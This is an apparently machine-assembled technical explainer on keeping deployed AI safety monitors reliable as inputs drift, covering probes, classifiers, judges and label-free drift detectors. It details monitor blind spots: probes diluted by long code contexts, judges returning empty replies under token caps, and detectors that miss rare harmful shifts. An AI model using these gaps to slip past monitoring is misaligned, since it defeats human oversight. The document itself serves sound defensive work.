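# When to keep, adapt or retrain a deployed AI safety monitor as its inputs change

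## The monitor, the drift and the three choices

A safety monitor is a classifier that runs beside an AI system and flags harmful requests, harmful outputs or suspicious internal states. The operator trains it before release on examples with known answers, then runs it on live traffic. Over time, people send longer inputs, new kinds of abuse appear, the company rewrites its policy, and a newer language model replaces the one the monitor was built for. The operator must repeatedly decide whether to keep the monitor as it is, adapt it with a small correction or retrain it, usually without knowing how many harmful requests it now misses.

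A deployed application typically sends every prompt and its response to such a classifier (*Regime-Conditional Verification*, 2026). Because there is no agreed formal definition of safety for language models, "unsafe" in practice means whatever the classifier flags.

Monitors take several forms. A text classifier scores the text of a request or reply; a well-known example is Llama Guard, a language model fine-tuned for this job. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that applies a policy written into its prompt. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this approach, which can let the operator change the policy by editing the prompt. A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes as input the monitored model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while it processes a text. Because the model computes them anyway, a probe costs very little to run.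 In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) estimate that running a probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as running a language-model judge.

Large providers combine these forms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic design in which a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a stronger pair of classifiers, which alone can refuse. The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a trial, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. OpenAI also puts small, fast classifiers ahead of a slower reasoning model, according to the overview in *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models.

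### Scores, thresholds and rates

Most monitors turn an input *x* into a score *s(x)*, and the operator picks a threshold *T*. The monitor flags *x* if *s(x)* ≥ *T*. (A judge often returns a verdict directly, in which case the wording of its prompt does the threshold's work.) Two rates describe the result:

- catch rate = P(*s(x)* ≥ *T* given that *x* is harmful)
- false-positive rate = P(*s(x)* ≥ *T* given that *x* is benign)

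The catch rate and the false alarm rate together make up the operating point. Lowering *T* can only raise both, so the operator has to accept more false alarms to get a higher catch rate.

An invented service receives 100,000 requests a day, 500 of them harmful. Its monitor flags 1% of the 99,500 benign requests, which is 995, and catches 90% of the harmful ones, which is 450. Of the 1,445 flags a day, about 31% are therefore correct. This share is low because harmful requests are so rare that even a 1% error rate on benign requests produces more false flags than there are harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the monitor is bad. The table adds two cases in which the same monitor performs worse, with the false-positive rate held at 1%.

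| Condition | Catch rate | Caught per day | Missed per day | Flags per day | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 450 | 50 | 1,445 | 31% |
| Weakened | 80% | 400 | 100 | 1,395 | 29% |
| Failing | 60% | 300 | 200 | 1,295 | 23% |

Researchers often report a different number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half:

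AUROC = P(*S⁺* > *S⁻*) + ½ P(*S⁺* = *S⁻*)

Here *S⁺* is the score of a harmful input and *S⁻* that of a benign one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ordering and 0.5 means none. The formula does not include *T*, so AUROC is useful for comparing monitors but can be misleading when running one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an extreme case. A probe on an AI agent reached an AUROC of 0.92, yet at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it detected none of the 38 test cases that contained an unsafe act. The test was strict because the 5% limit applied to each task, with ten attempts per task. Even a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent attempts. The 38 cases also fell just short of the 40 that the test plan required. Despite these limitations, the result shows that a probe can have a high AUROC and still miss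 every unsafe case in a test at its chosen threshold.

The false-positive rate can drift in the same way. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, froze them, and replaced the underlying language model with publicly released updates. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of them. For the invented service, that would mean flagging about 15,000 benign requests a day instead of 995. Adding the same amount to every score is enough to cause this, because it preserves the order of the scores but pushes many benign prompts over the threshold.

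### Four kinds of drift

Drift is a change after deployment in the distribution of the monitor's inputs, or in which inputs count as harmful. Statisticians call this dataset shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as any change in the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) of inputs *x* and labels *y*. That distribution can be factored as P(*y*|*x*)P(*x*) or as P(*x*|*y*)P(*y*), and the kinds of drift differ in which factor changes.

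In covariate drift, P(*x*) changes but P(*y*|*x*) does not. For example, programmers might begin to paste whole code repositories into a chat that used to receive short questions. A request for attack code is as harmful as before, but it now sits inside a million tokens (word fragments) of ordinary code. A monitor's measured quality depends on the mix of inputs used to test it. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), probes had an AUROC of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test, but the same probes had an AUROC of 0.701 to 0.860 on a set of closely matched requests.

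Concept drift is a change in P(*y*|*x*), meaning that the same input gets a different correct label. A policy revision causes this immediately. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had moderators label 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote under an old and a revised policy on hostility between men and women. The revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts. Averaged over four risk levels, the precision of a fine-tuned classifier (the share of its assignments to a level that are right) fell from 77.2% to 65.1%, and its recall (the share of each level's posts that it finds) fell from 76.6% to 65.6%. Events can also cause concept drift without a policy revision. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) points to new conspiracy theories and dangerous challenges, which can make a harmless phrase harmful.

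Label shift changes P(*y*), the share of requests that are harmful, while harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before. Medical researchers also call it prevalence shift, and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) illustrates it with a pandemic, in which the same symptoms more often indicate the disease. In moderation, a news event might double the invented service's harmful requests to 1,000 a day, all phrased in familiar ways. The monitor would still catch 90% of them, but it would miss 100 a day instead of 50. The share of flags that are correct would rise from 31% to about 48%, so the people who review flags would think that things had improved.

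Data corruption is a fault in the data pipeline, with no change in the users or the rules. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found an instance in language-model judges that reason before they answer. Under a cap of 16 tokens per reply, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro each returned no valid score on any of 100 prompts, because hidden reasoning used up the tokens. The surrounding software then recorded a default score for the empty reply. A cap that passes a test on benign prompts may still be too low for other prompts. To return a valid score half the time, o3 needed a cap of 46 tokens on benign prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with an attack string attached. Prompt length alone may explain part of that gap.

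Real drift mixes these kinds, but they need different remedies. For example, a new threshold does not fix a judge that returns empty replies.

### Why the failure is silent

Ordinary software tends to produce an error message when it breaks, but Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly* that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". A classifier returns a score for any input, even one unlike anything in its training data, so somebody has to look at the request to learn that the score was wrong. Reviewers look at flagged requests and can find the false alarms there, but nobody looks at the unflagged requests, which contain the misses. In the healthy condition, 50 of the 98,555 unflagged requests are harmful. For these, the label delay, which is the time between a monitor's decision and learning whether it was right, can be infinite. Leong estimates that periodic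 offline evaluation may take days or weeks to detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 80%.

The flag count is a poor substitute for labels. Between the healthy and the failing condition, it drops by a tenth, which a quiet weekend could also cause, while misses quadruple. The count can even stay the same if harmful requests increase as the monitor gets worse. Suppose the catch rate falls to 60% just as harmful requests rise from 500 to 750 a day. The monitor still catches 450 and flags about 1,442 requests in all, 31% of them correctly. The review team sees the same numbers as it did when the monitor was healthy, but the service misses 300 harmful requests a day instead of 50.

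Tests on the incoming text or on the scores can detect change without labels, but the change that matters may be small. *DriftGuard* (2026), which presents a framework for toxicity moderation, starts from the problem that overall drift in the text can stay modest while the model misses more of the harmful content. At the invented service, one in 200 requests is harmful, so even a complete change in the wording of those requests would barely move an average over all traffic.

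The monitor's own confidence doesn't reliably show when it is failing, either. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added noise to the embeddings (a language model's numerical summaries of a text) that a toxicity classifier takes as input. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, the level of random guessing. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8. This shows that a classifier can stay confident after losing all its skill. It is weak evidence on how often real updates destroy skill, because the noise was artificial and large. By the paper's formula, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 in each of some 900 dimensions, which adds up to about 60% of the embedding's length. AUROC barely changed after the real updates in Shire and Kim's comparisons.

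Operators who use a judge supplied by another company also face the risk that the supplier may change it without notice. In March 2023, developers noticed that GPT-4 was following instructions differently. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that forum posts revealed the change about a week after it began, and that no production alert fired.

### Short inputs and long ones: the Gemini probes

In a study published in January 2026, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured covariate drift in a monitor meant for real use. They trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nearly all of the 3,175 training examples were short, single-turn prompts. They then tested the probes on short attacks of under 10,000 tokens and on long ones made by placing a harmful request before, after or inside a large body of code. Benign long prompts, built in a similar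 way, averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The team set thresholds using separate validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Benign long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |
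| Redesigned probe, short training only | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| 20-head maximum-based probe, short training only | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The linear probe scores each token and takes the mean. A harmful request of 100 tokens among 900,000 contributes one part in 9,000 to that mean, so the surrounding code almost entirely determines the result. An attention probe weights the tokens by learned importance and does somewhat better, but its weights are also spread over the whole input. On long prompts, the attention probe flagged no benign inputs but missed seven attacks in eight, so tracking false alarms alone would not have revealed the problem.

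Training on long inputs fixed this but cost 22 times as much, because the activations did not fit in the accelerators' memory and the team had to move them in and out. The redesigned probe fixed most of the problem without any long training data. It takes a weighted average within a sliding window of ten tokens and reports the highest result, so the length of the rest of the input hardly matters. A cruder design, which keeps only the highest-scoring token for each of its 20 heads, caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the benign long prompts, which would make it useless in deployment.

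These results come from comparing test sets, with synthetic long prompts, not from tracking a live monitor as it degraded. Even with the length problem fixed, the redesigned probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, and the one trained on long inputs missed 29%. Still, the figures show that a small shift in traffic can lower the catch rate noticeably. If the invented service ran the attention probe, its catch rate would fall from 90% to 80% once about 13% of harmful requests arrived inside long inputs, and to 60% at about 39%.

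### Keep, adapt or retrain

An operator who suspects drift has three main choices: keep the monitor, adapt it or retrain it.

Keeping the monitor means leaving it and its threshold unchanged. This requires no labels or time and cannot introduce a new fault, but any existing harm continues. In the weakened condition, the monitor has 50 more misses a day than the healthy monitor, and in the failing condition it has 150 more. Keeping is right more often than it seems, because many alarms are about harmless changes.

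Adapting a monitor means making a correction that takes little effort, such as setting a new threshold, recalibrating the scores or doing a small refit. Some corrections need no new labels. Shire and Kim ran stored benign prompts through the updated model and set the threshold so that 1% of them scored above it. This brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Concept drift takes more work because someone must decide what the new labels are. The moderation system that Lu and colleagues propose compares each post with stored precedents. After they relabelled the affected precedents, it held 82.9% precision and 82.8% recall under the new policy without any training, though this is the designers' own test. The risk of adapting is that it corrects the wrong problem. A new threshold doesn't change how the monitor ranks inputs, so if harmful inputs no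 longer score above benign ones, no threshold will separate them.

Retraining means fitting the monitor again on recent data. It can restore the ordering itself, but it takes the most work and time of the three choices and carries the most risk. Labelling the RedNote posts took 20 expert moderators, with double-blind checks on a tenth of the annotations in each of five rounds. The new monitor must then be trained, tested and released, and the old one stays in service until that is done. If the whole process takes two weeks, a failing monitor misses 2,800 harmful requests in that time, compared with 700 for a healthy one. The new monitor may also have a fault that the old one did not, like the probe that flagged 82% of benign long prompts.

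Present evidence supports checking the monitor after every update of the underlying model, and retraining it if the ordering has gone. Sahoo and colleagues want retraining to be mandatory after every update, which is too strong because they base it on a simulated collapse of the ordering. In the real updates that Shire and Kim examined, the ordering survived and the threshold needed repair. Checks are still needed because Shire and Kim's study covers only benign updates and a modest number of models.

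Two supporting actions give the operator more time. A fallback is a safer temporary mode, such as human review or a language-model judge on all traffic, for use while the operator does not trust the monitor. It needs no training data, but reviewers who can handle 1,445 flags a day cannot read 100,000 requests, and running a judge on every request loses the saving that made the probe attractive. A rollback returns to the previous version of the monitor, or of the model beneath it. It is quick and needs no labels, if the operator kept the old version and its threshold. It helps only when a release caused the damage, because if the users have changed, the old monitor will still receive the new inputs.

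Labels, reviewers' hours, users' delays and missed attacks have no natural common unit, so the operator of the invented service measures them all in missed harmful requests. A training run or a day of human review counts as the number of misses the operator would accept to avoid it. When the monitor is failing, a fallback that restores the 90% catch rate prevents 150 misses a day, so it is worth using as long as running it counts as fewer than 150 misses a day.

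## Detecting drift without labels

Labels arrive late or never, but the operator has every input and score immediately. A label-free drift detector compares recent inputs or scores with older ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. The operator has to choose a reference sample, a statistic to measure the difference, and a threshold for the alarm.

Several of the best-known drift detectors can't be used without labels because they track the model's error rate. DDM (Drift Detection Method) keeps a running error rate and signals drift when it rises well above its lowest value so far, usually by three standard deviations. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) adds that DDM can become insensitive over long periods because it averages over everything since the last drift. ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent values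 and drops the older part when its average differs too much from that of the newer part. It works on any bounded number, including a monitor's scores, but researchers normally run it on errors, which requires labels.

Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, point out that much of the research assumes that true labels are available immediately. Label-free methods instead assume that a change in the inputs or predictions indicates that performance may have fallen, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) explains. This assumption is often wrong for a safety monitor, because its inputs or predictions can change without hurting performance, and its performance can fall without such a change.

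### The reference sample

The reference should come from a period when the operator had reason to trust the monitor, ideally just after someone tested it on labelled data. The reference can stay fixed or move with the traffic. If the operator compares each week only with the week before, a slow drift may never show up. A reference that grows as it absorbs new inputs has a similar weakness. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) ran a test with a growing reference on 50 simulated streams. When the harmful shift came at the very start, the test could not detect it because the reference filled up with shifted data. When the shift came a little later, only a small fraction of runs detected a change that cut accuracy by more than 10%.

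Comparing inputs with a frozen reference sample can reveal slow drift, but harmless changes also accumulate until the alarm never stops. Leong therefore recommends a rolling reference for long deployments. It takes few extra resources to keep both a frozen sample from the last labelled test, to catch slow drift, and a rolling sample of recent inputs, to catch sudden changes.

Using more reference scores can make a drift detector much more sensitive. In one of Leong's experiments, 30% of the inputs in a stream gradually became harmful. The detector found the change in 4 of 10 streams with 100 reference scores, and in all 10 with 500, because a less noisy reference allowed a lower alarm threshold (0.187 instead of 0.292). Reference scores need no labels, so there is little reason to use only a few.

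### Comparing scores with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of scores. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of scores in a sample that are at or below *x*. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*_recent(*x*) − *F*_ref(*x*)|

It responds to any change in the distribution, whether the scores move up, spread out or split into two groups. For *n* recent and *m* reference scores, the usual large-sample rule declares a difference at the 5% level when

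*D* > 1.358 × √((*n* + *m*) / (*nm*))

The rule requires independent scores and a single test planned in advance. With 100 scores in each window, the critical value is about 0.19. With 100,000 in each window, which is a full day of scores at the invented service, it is about 0.006.

Even a whole day of traffic is too little to find the change that matters most. Harmful requests are 0.5% of the service's traffic, so its score distribution is a mixture:

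*F* = 0.995 × *F*_benign + 0.005 × *F*_harmful

If only the harmful part changes, *F* changes by 0.005 times the change in *F*_harmful, and no distribution function can change by more than 1. So if every harmful request went from the highest possible score to the lowest, the gap would be 0.005, still below the critical value of 0.006. The test would usually miss this change, even though the monitor would no longer catch any harmful requests.

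The table gives the window size at which the critical value falls to the expected gap. With a window of that size, the test detects the change roughly half the time. The first row uses the worst case from Shire and Kim's model updates.

| Change at the invented service | Gap in the score distribution | Scores needed in each window | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate rises from 1% to 15% | 0.14 | 190 | 3 minutes |
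| Every harmful score falls from top to bottom | 0.005 | 148,000 | 1.5 days |
| Catch rate falls from 90% to 60% | 0.0015 | 1.6 million | 16 days |

The KS test is good at detecting faults that waste reviewers' time but often misses faults that let harm through. Larger windows help only up to a point, because a test that can detect a gap of 0.0015 will also raise an alarm when 0.15% of the traffic changes for a harmless reason, which probably happens every week.

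Part of the weakness comes from the KS test, which applies the same critical value across the whole range of scores, even though the curves are much less noisy near the top, where few scores fall. The operator can use that lower noise by directly testing the share of requests that score above the monitor's threshold. If requests were independent, the healthy service's 1,445 daily flags would vary with a standard deviation of about 38. The failing monitor's 1,295 flags are 150 fewer, or about four standard deviations, so this test could detect the failure in a day. But a drop in the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.85%, which would be an improvement, would remove the same number of flags, and more data would not show which had happened.

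### Comparing embeddings with maximum mean discrepancy

Two very different requests can both score 0.02, so a change in the inputs may leave the scores alone. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) looks for changes in the embeddings instead. It starts from a kernel *k*(*x*, *y*), a measure of how similar two embeddings are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. For a reference distribution *P* and a recent distribution *Q*,

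MMD² = E[*k*(*X*, *X*′)] + E[*k*(*Y*, *Y*′)] − 2 E[*k*(*X*, *Y*)]

where *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from *P*, and *Y* and *Y*′ are independent draws from *Q*. The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample and the last is the similarity between them. If the distributions are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) explains that the converse holds only for "characteristic" kernels, of which the Gaussian is one. With other kernels, two different distributions can have an MMD of zero.

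The width σ determines how close two points must be to count as similar. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) gives the common rule of thumb of setting σ to the median distance between pairs of sample points. To set the alarm threshold, the operator can pool embeddings, split them at random into two groups, compute MMD², and repeat this perhaps 1,000 times. The 95th percentile of the results is the threshold for one test at the 5% level. The shuffling is valid only if the embeddings are interchangeable when nothing has changed, which isn't true of messages from the same conversation.

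Rare harm is a problem here too. If only the harmful 0.5% of requests change, MMD shrinks by a factor of 200 and MMD² by a factor of 40,000. The standard estimate also compares every pair of embeddings, so two windows of 100,000 require about 20 billion comparisons. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) argues that such tests get weaker in high dimensions, and the classifiers Leong studied have embeddings with 768 to 4,096 dimensions.

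One way around this is to reduce the inputs to fewer dimensions before testing them. Rabanser and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on image data with artificial shifts, and found that two-sample tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier performed best. A monitor's scores are outputs of this kind, so it makes sense to test them first and add MMD as a second check.

### Adding up small changes: CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

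A window test discards everything older than the window. CUSUM (cumulative sum) instead adds up small deviations until they are too large to be chance. *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods* (2017) gives the rule as

*g*_t = max(0, *g*_{t−1} + *x*_t − δ), with an alarm when *g*_t > λ

Here *x*_t is the quantity the operator tracks, measured so that drift makes it larger. Subtracting the allowance δ at every step brings the sum back towards zero while there is no drift. The allowance should lie between the normal average of *x*_t and its average after the smallest drift worth detecting.

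At the invented service, *x*_t is the shortfall in flags on day *t*, or 1,445 minus the day's count per 100,000 requests, with δ set to 25 and λ to 190. While the monitor is healthy, the shortfall averages zero, so subtracting δ each day tends to keep the sum near zero. If the monitor weakens to an 80% catch rate, the shortfall averages 50, the sum climbs by about 25 a day, and the alarm comes after about eight days. By then the service has missed 400 more harmful requests than it would have with a healthy monitor. A rule that tests each day separately for a drop of three standard deviations would take about three weeks. These figures assume that requests are independent and that harmful requests hold steady at 500 a day. If harmful requests rise, they can mask the drop in flags, in which case CUSUM will not raise an alarm.

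Page–Hinkley is a variant for operators who don't know the normal average beforehand. It replaces the fixed target with the running mean of all values so far, *x̄*_i:

*m*_t = the sum over *i* ≤ *t* of (*x*_i − *x̄*_i − δ), with an alarm when *m*_t − min(*m*_1, …, *m*_t) > λ

The drawback is that slow drift pulls the running mean along with it, so the deviations stay small.

Leong compared CUSUM with the KS test in a simulation that mixed a constant share of shifted inputs into a benign stream. A KS test on windows of 100 needed a 20% share to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. CUSUM did so at a 4% share, after about 930 inputs. At a 12% share, CUSUM took 88 inputs, while the KS test took 1,421 and detected the change in only 55% of streams. The shifted scores were drawn from a fitted normal curve rather than measured, and every detector started exactly when the shift did. Even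 a 4% share is eight times the total share of harmful requests at the invented service.

### Why repeated testing inflates false alarms

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. An operator who runs it once a day on separate data has a 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month, and should expect about 18 in a year. A sliding window that moves forward one request at a time gives correlated results, so this formula doesn't apply, but the chance of a false alarm still grows the longer the test is in use.

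Null simulation calibrates the threshold for the whole run instead of for a single test. The operator takes streams of traffic in which nothing changed, runs the complete detector over each and records the highest value the statistic reaches. If the threshold is the 97th percentile of these maxima, about 3% of such streams will set off a false alarm. This accounts for overlapping windows without any theory. The null streams must resemble live traffic and last as long as the period the operator wants to cover, because a threshold calibrated on streams of 500 requests doesn't guarantee the same false alarm rate over a month of traffic.

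Setting a threshold also takes many streams. Leong used 50 for each threshold, so each one depended on the two or three most extreme streams. The target false-alarm rate was 3%, but measured rates ranged from 2.0% for one classifier to 9.5% for another. Noise in the thresholds may partly explain this, but Leong did not test it.

### Betting tests and Ville's inequality

A betting test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs and however often the operator looks at it. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) sets out the method. The test starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. In the version that Leong used, each new score *x*_t multiplies the wealth:

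*W*_t = *W*_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t(*x*_t − μ₀))

Here μ₀ is the average score before any drift, and λ_t is now the stake, which the test sets using earlier scores only. If nothing has changed, *x*_t equals μ₀ on average, so the bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then says that

P(*W*_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game, cannot go into debt, and stops on reaching 20 has at most a one in 20 chance of getting there. If the chance were higher, the gambler's expected wealth would exceed the starting money, and the game would not be fair. Without drift, an alarm set at a wealth of 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever going off, and an alarm set at 100 has at most a 1% chance. After real drift, the bets become favourable and the wealth can grow exponentially. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024),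 it reached up to 10²⁰⁰ on corrupted images.

For the guarantee to hold, the scores must be bounded, the stake must not depend on the score it bets on, and the expected score, given everything that came before, must equal μ₀. The last condition is hard to meet. Operators have to estimate μ₀, and in Leong's simulations this led to more false alarms. They occurred in 0.0% to 0.8% of streams with the true mean, 1.0% to 4.5% with a mean estimated from 500 scores, and 0.2% to 2.2% with one estimated from 2,000. In live traffic, one user's long conversation can also produce a run of high scores without any drift. Sampling across separate sessions reduces this dependence between scores but may not remove it.

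Some betting tests use ranks instead of a mean: they bet on where each new score falls among the reference scores. This introduces a subtler error. Suppose the reference is a single score. The first new score is equally likely to fall above or below it. If it falls above, the reference was probably on the low side, so the next score will also fall above it with probability 2/3, not 1/2. A test that keeps assuming 1/2 treats an unlucky reference as evidence of drift. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, derive the exact odds. A reference of *n* scores divides the scale into *n* + 1 gaps, and the *t*-th new score falls in gap *j* with probability

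(1 + the number of earlier new scores in gap *j*) / (*n* + *t*)

Betting against these odds restores Ville's guarantee without an estimate of μ₀. The scores must still be independent draws from one distribution before any drift. The 5% limit is an average over possible reference samples, so an operator with an unlucky sample may face a higher risk of a false alarm. Kuang and Xia prove that this is unavoidable, because a test that kept the limit for every reference sample and every distribution would detect real drift no more than 5% of the time.

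They also prove that a small set of reference scores limits what any such test can find, even if it runs forever. For normally distributed scores that shift by a tenth of a standard deviation, their formula puts the chance of ever detecting the shift at no more than 26% with 100 reference scores and 94% with 1,000. The limit remains because new traffic adds information about the current scores but not about the earlier ones.

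The choice of bet also affects which changes a test can detect. A bet on scores moving up or down has almost no power against a symmetric change, in which scores spread out in both directions. In simulations with 1,000 reference scores and 1,000 new ones, Kuang and Xia's directional test almost never detected three such changes, while a test that bet on spread almost always did. Splitting the initial wealth between the two bets reduced performance only slightly.

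A betting test usually loses wealth during long periods without drift and has to win it back once drift begins. *Betting on Moments* (2026) discusses versions of CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure that reduce the effect of these early losses. These versions limit how often false alarms occur, but not the chance of ever having one. The method in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) does limit that chance. It spreads the initial wealth over many possible starting times, so that some of it has not yet been bet when drift begins.

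When Leong gave the KS test and the betting test the same 500 reference scores, the KS test took 27.5 inputs on average to detect an abrupt shift and the betting test took 35.7. The advantage of the betting test is that its false-alarm limit holds however long the test runs, if the operator can meet its conditions.

### Leong's benchmark on safety classifiers

Leong's 2026 study is the most direct evidence on how these tools behave with safety monitors. It covers four classifiers: Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma, and two much smaller models, a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation. Each stream held 500 benign prompts followed by 300 shifted ones. The five kinds of shift were paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish (Singaporean English), harmful passages inside long benign text, jailbreak prompts from public collections, and harmful prompts with an attack string attached. The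 study tested each classifier on each kind of shift with 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200 scores, for a total of 800 test cells.

A KS test on the scores, with a frozen reference and a simulated threshold, succeeded in 694 of 800 cells (86.8%). Success meant an alarm after the shift began and no alarm on a matching stream without a shift. The test raised an alarm on every shifted stream, and all 106 failures were false alarms, either before the shift or on the matching stream. With windows of 100, the mean latency was 39.7 inputs after the shift began. The table gives the mean latency for each combination, averaged over both window sizes.

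| Kind of shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long benign text | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Attack string | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

Llama Guard's detector took more than twice as long to detect paraphrases as attack strings, while DeBERTa's took longer to detect attack strings. An operator who changes monitors therefore cannot assume that the old detector's expected delay applies to the new one.

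As Leong acknowledges, the result is much narrower than the headline figure suggests. The reference was benign and the shifted prompts were mostly harmful, so the benchmark measured how quickly a detector responds when harmful prompts replace benign ones, not whether the monitor has lost accuracy. A monitor that scored every harmful prompt correctly would have set off the alarm at once, because its scores would have jumped. The change was also extreme. After 40 inputs, 40 of the 100 scores in the window came from shifted prompts, whereas a window of 100 at the invented service averages 0.5 harmful requests.

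The long-text condition shows that an alarm can have little to do with harm. The software cut each text to its first 1,000 characters, so the classifiers scored only the benign wrapper for 200 of the 300 examples. The detector still raised the alarm quickly, after about 25 inputs for DeBERTa.

In a smaller test, MMD on embeddings detected the shift in all 120 streams at the first full window of shifted inputs. Its false-alarm rate was 0% to 3.3% for three of the classifiers and 10% for Llama Guard, measured on only 30 benign windows per classifier. The windows in which it detected a shift contained only shifted inputs, so the test provides little evidence about whether MMD would detect rare harmful inputs.

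False alarms depended heavily on the traffic used for calibration. To imitate production traffic, Leong assembled a more varied benign stream of general chat, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. On this stream, the DeBERTa detector's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of creative writing. Recalibrating the threshold on the varied stream reduced the rate to 2.6%. The same experiment gave contradictory results for CUSUM. False alarms rose to nearly 100% in one run but barely moved from 6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two. An operator should calibrate any of these detectors on a sample of their own traffic, since the monitor's training data is likely to be too uniform.

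### Reading an alarm, and reading silence

If the calibration was sound, an alarm is good evidence that the inputs or scores differ from the reference, but weak evidence that the monitor is missing more harm. The cause could be a new group of customers who write fiction, or a faulty token cap that makes a judge return the same default score for every request. The operator should therefore investigate before retraining, starting with the data pipeline because faults there are common and quick to rule out.

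The next step is to find out which inputs changed. Rabanser and colleagues found it helpful to train a second classifier to tell recent inputs from reference inputs. The inputs it most confidently identifies as recent are the most typical of the change, and a person can read 50 of them in an hour. If they are ordinary programming questions, the reference inputs need updating. If they contain a new kind of abuse, the operator needs labels to learn how much of it the monitor misses.

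The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret than an alarm, because how much it tells us depends on what the detector could have found. At the invented service, the KS test may not raise an alarm even if the monitor catches nothing. Tests that use only inputs or scores also can't detect a change in policy. RedNote's revision changed the labels but not the posts, so any such test would have given the same result before and after.

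A detector built around the monitor's likely mistakes can do better than one that looks for any change. *Regime-Conditional Verification* trains small probes on the classifier's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong, then checks for a rise in likely errors, separately for passed and blocked requests. Training the probes requires labelled examples, but the monitoring does not. In tests on Llama Guard 3, the share of traffic from a new harm category rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The detector raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. That is a good result against a large campaign, but by the median alarm about 420 items from the new category had arrived, and their share of traffic was 23 times the invented service's entire rate of harmful requests. The method can also miss changes that do not affect the estimated error rates.

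An operator can test how sensitive a drift detector is by replaying stored traffic, replacing a known share of it with harmful requests that the monitor misses, and recording the smallest share that reliably triggers the alarm. Suppose that share is 4%, and a service receives 500 harmful requests a day, which make up less than 4% of its traffic. The monitor could miss all 500 every day without triggering the alarm, and the operator would find out only by labelling a sample of unflagged requests.

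## Measuring missed harm with few labels

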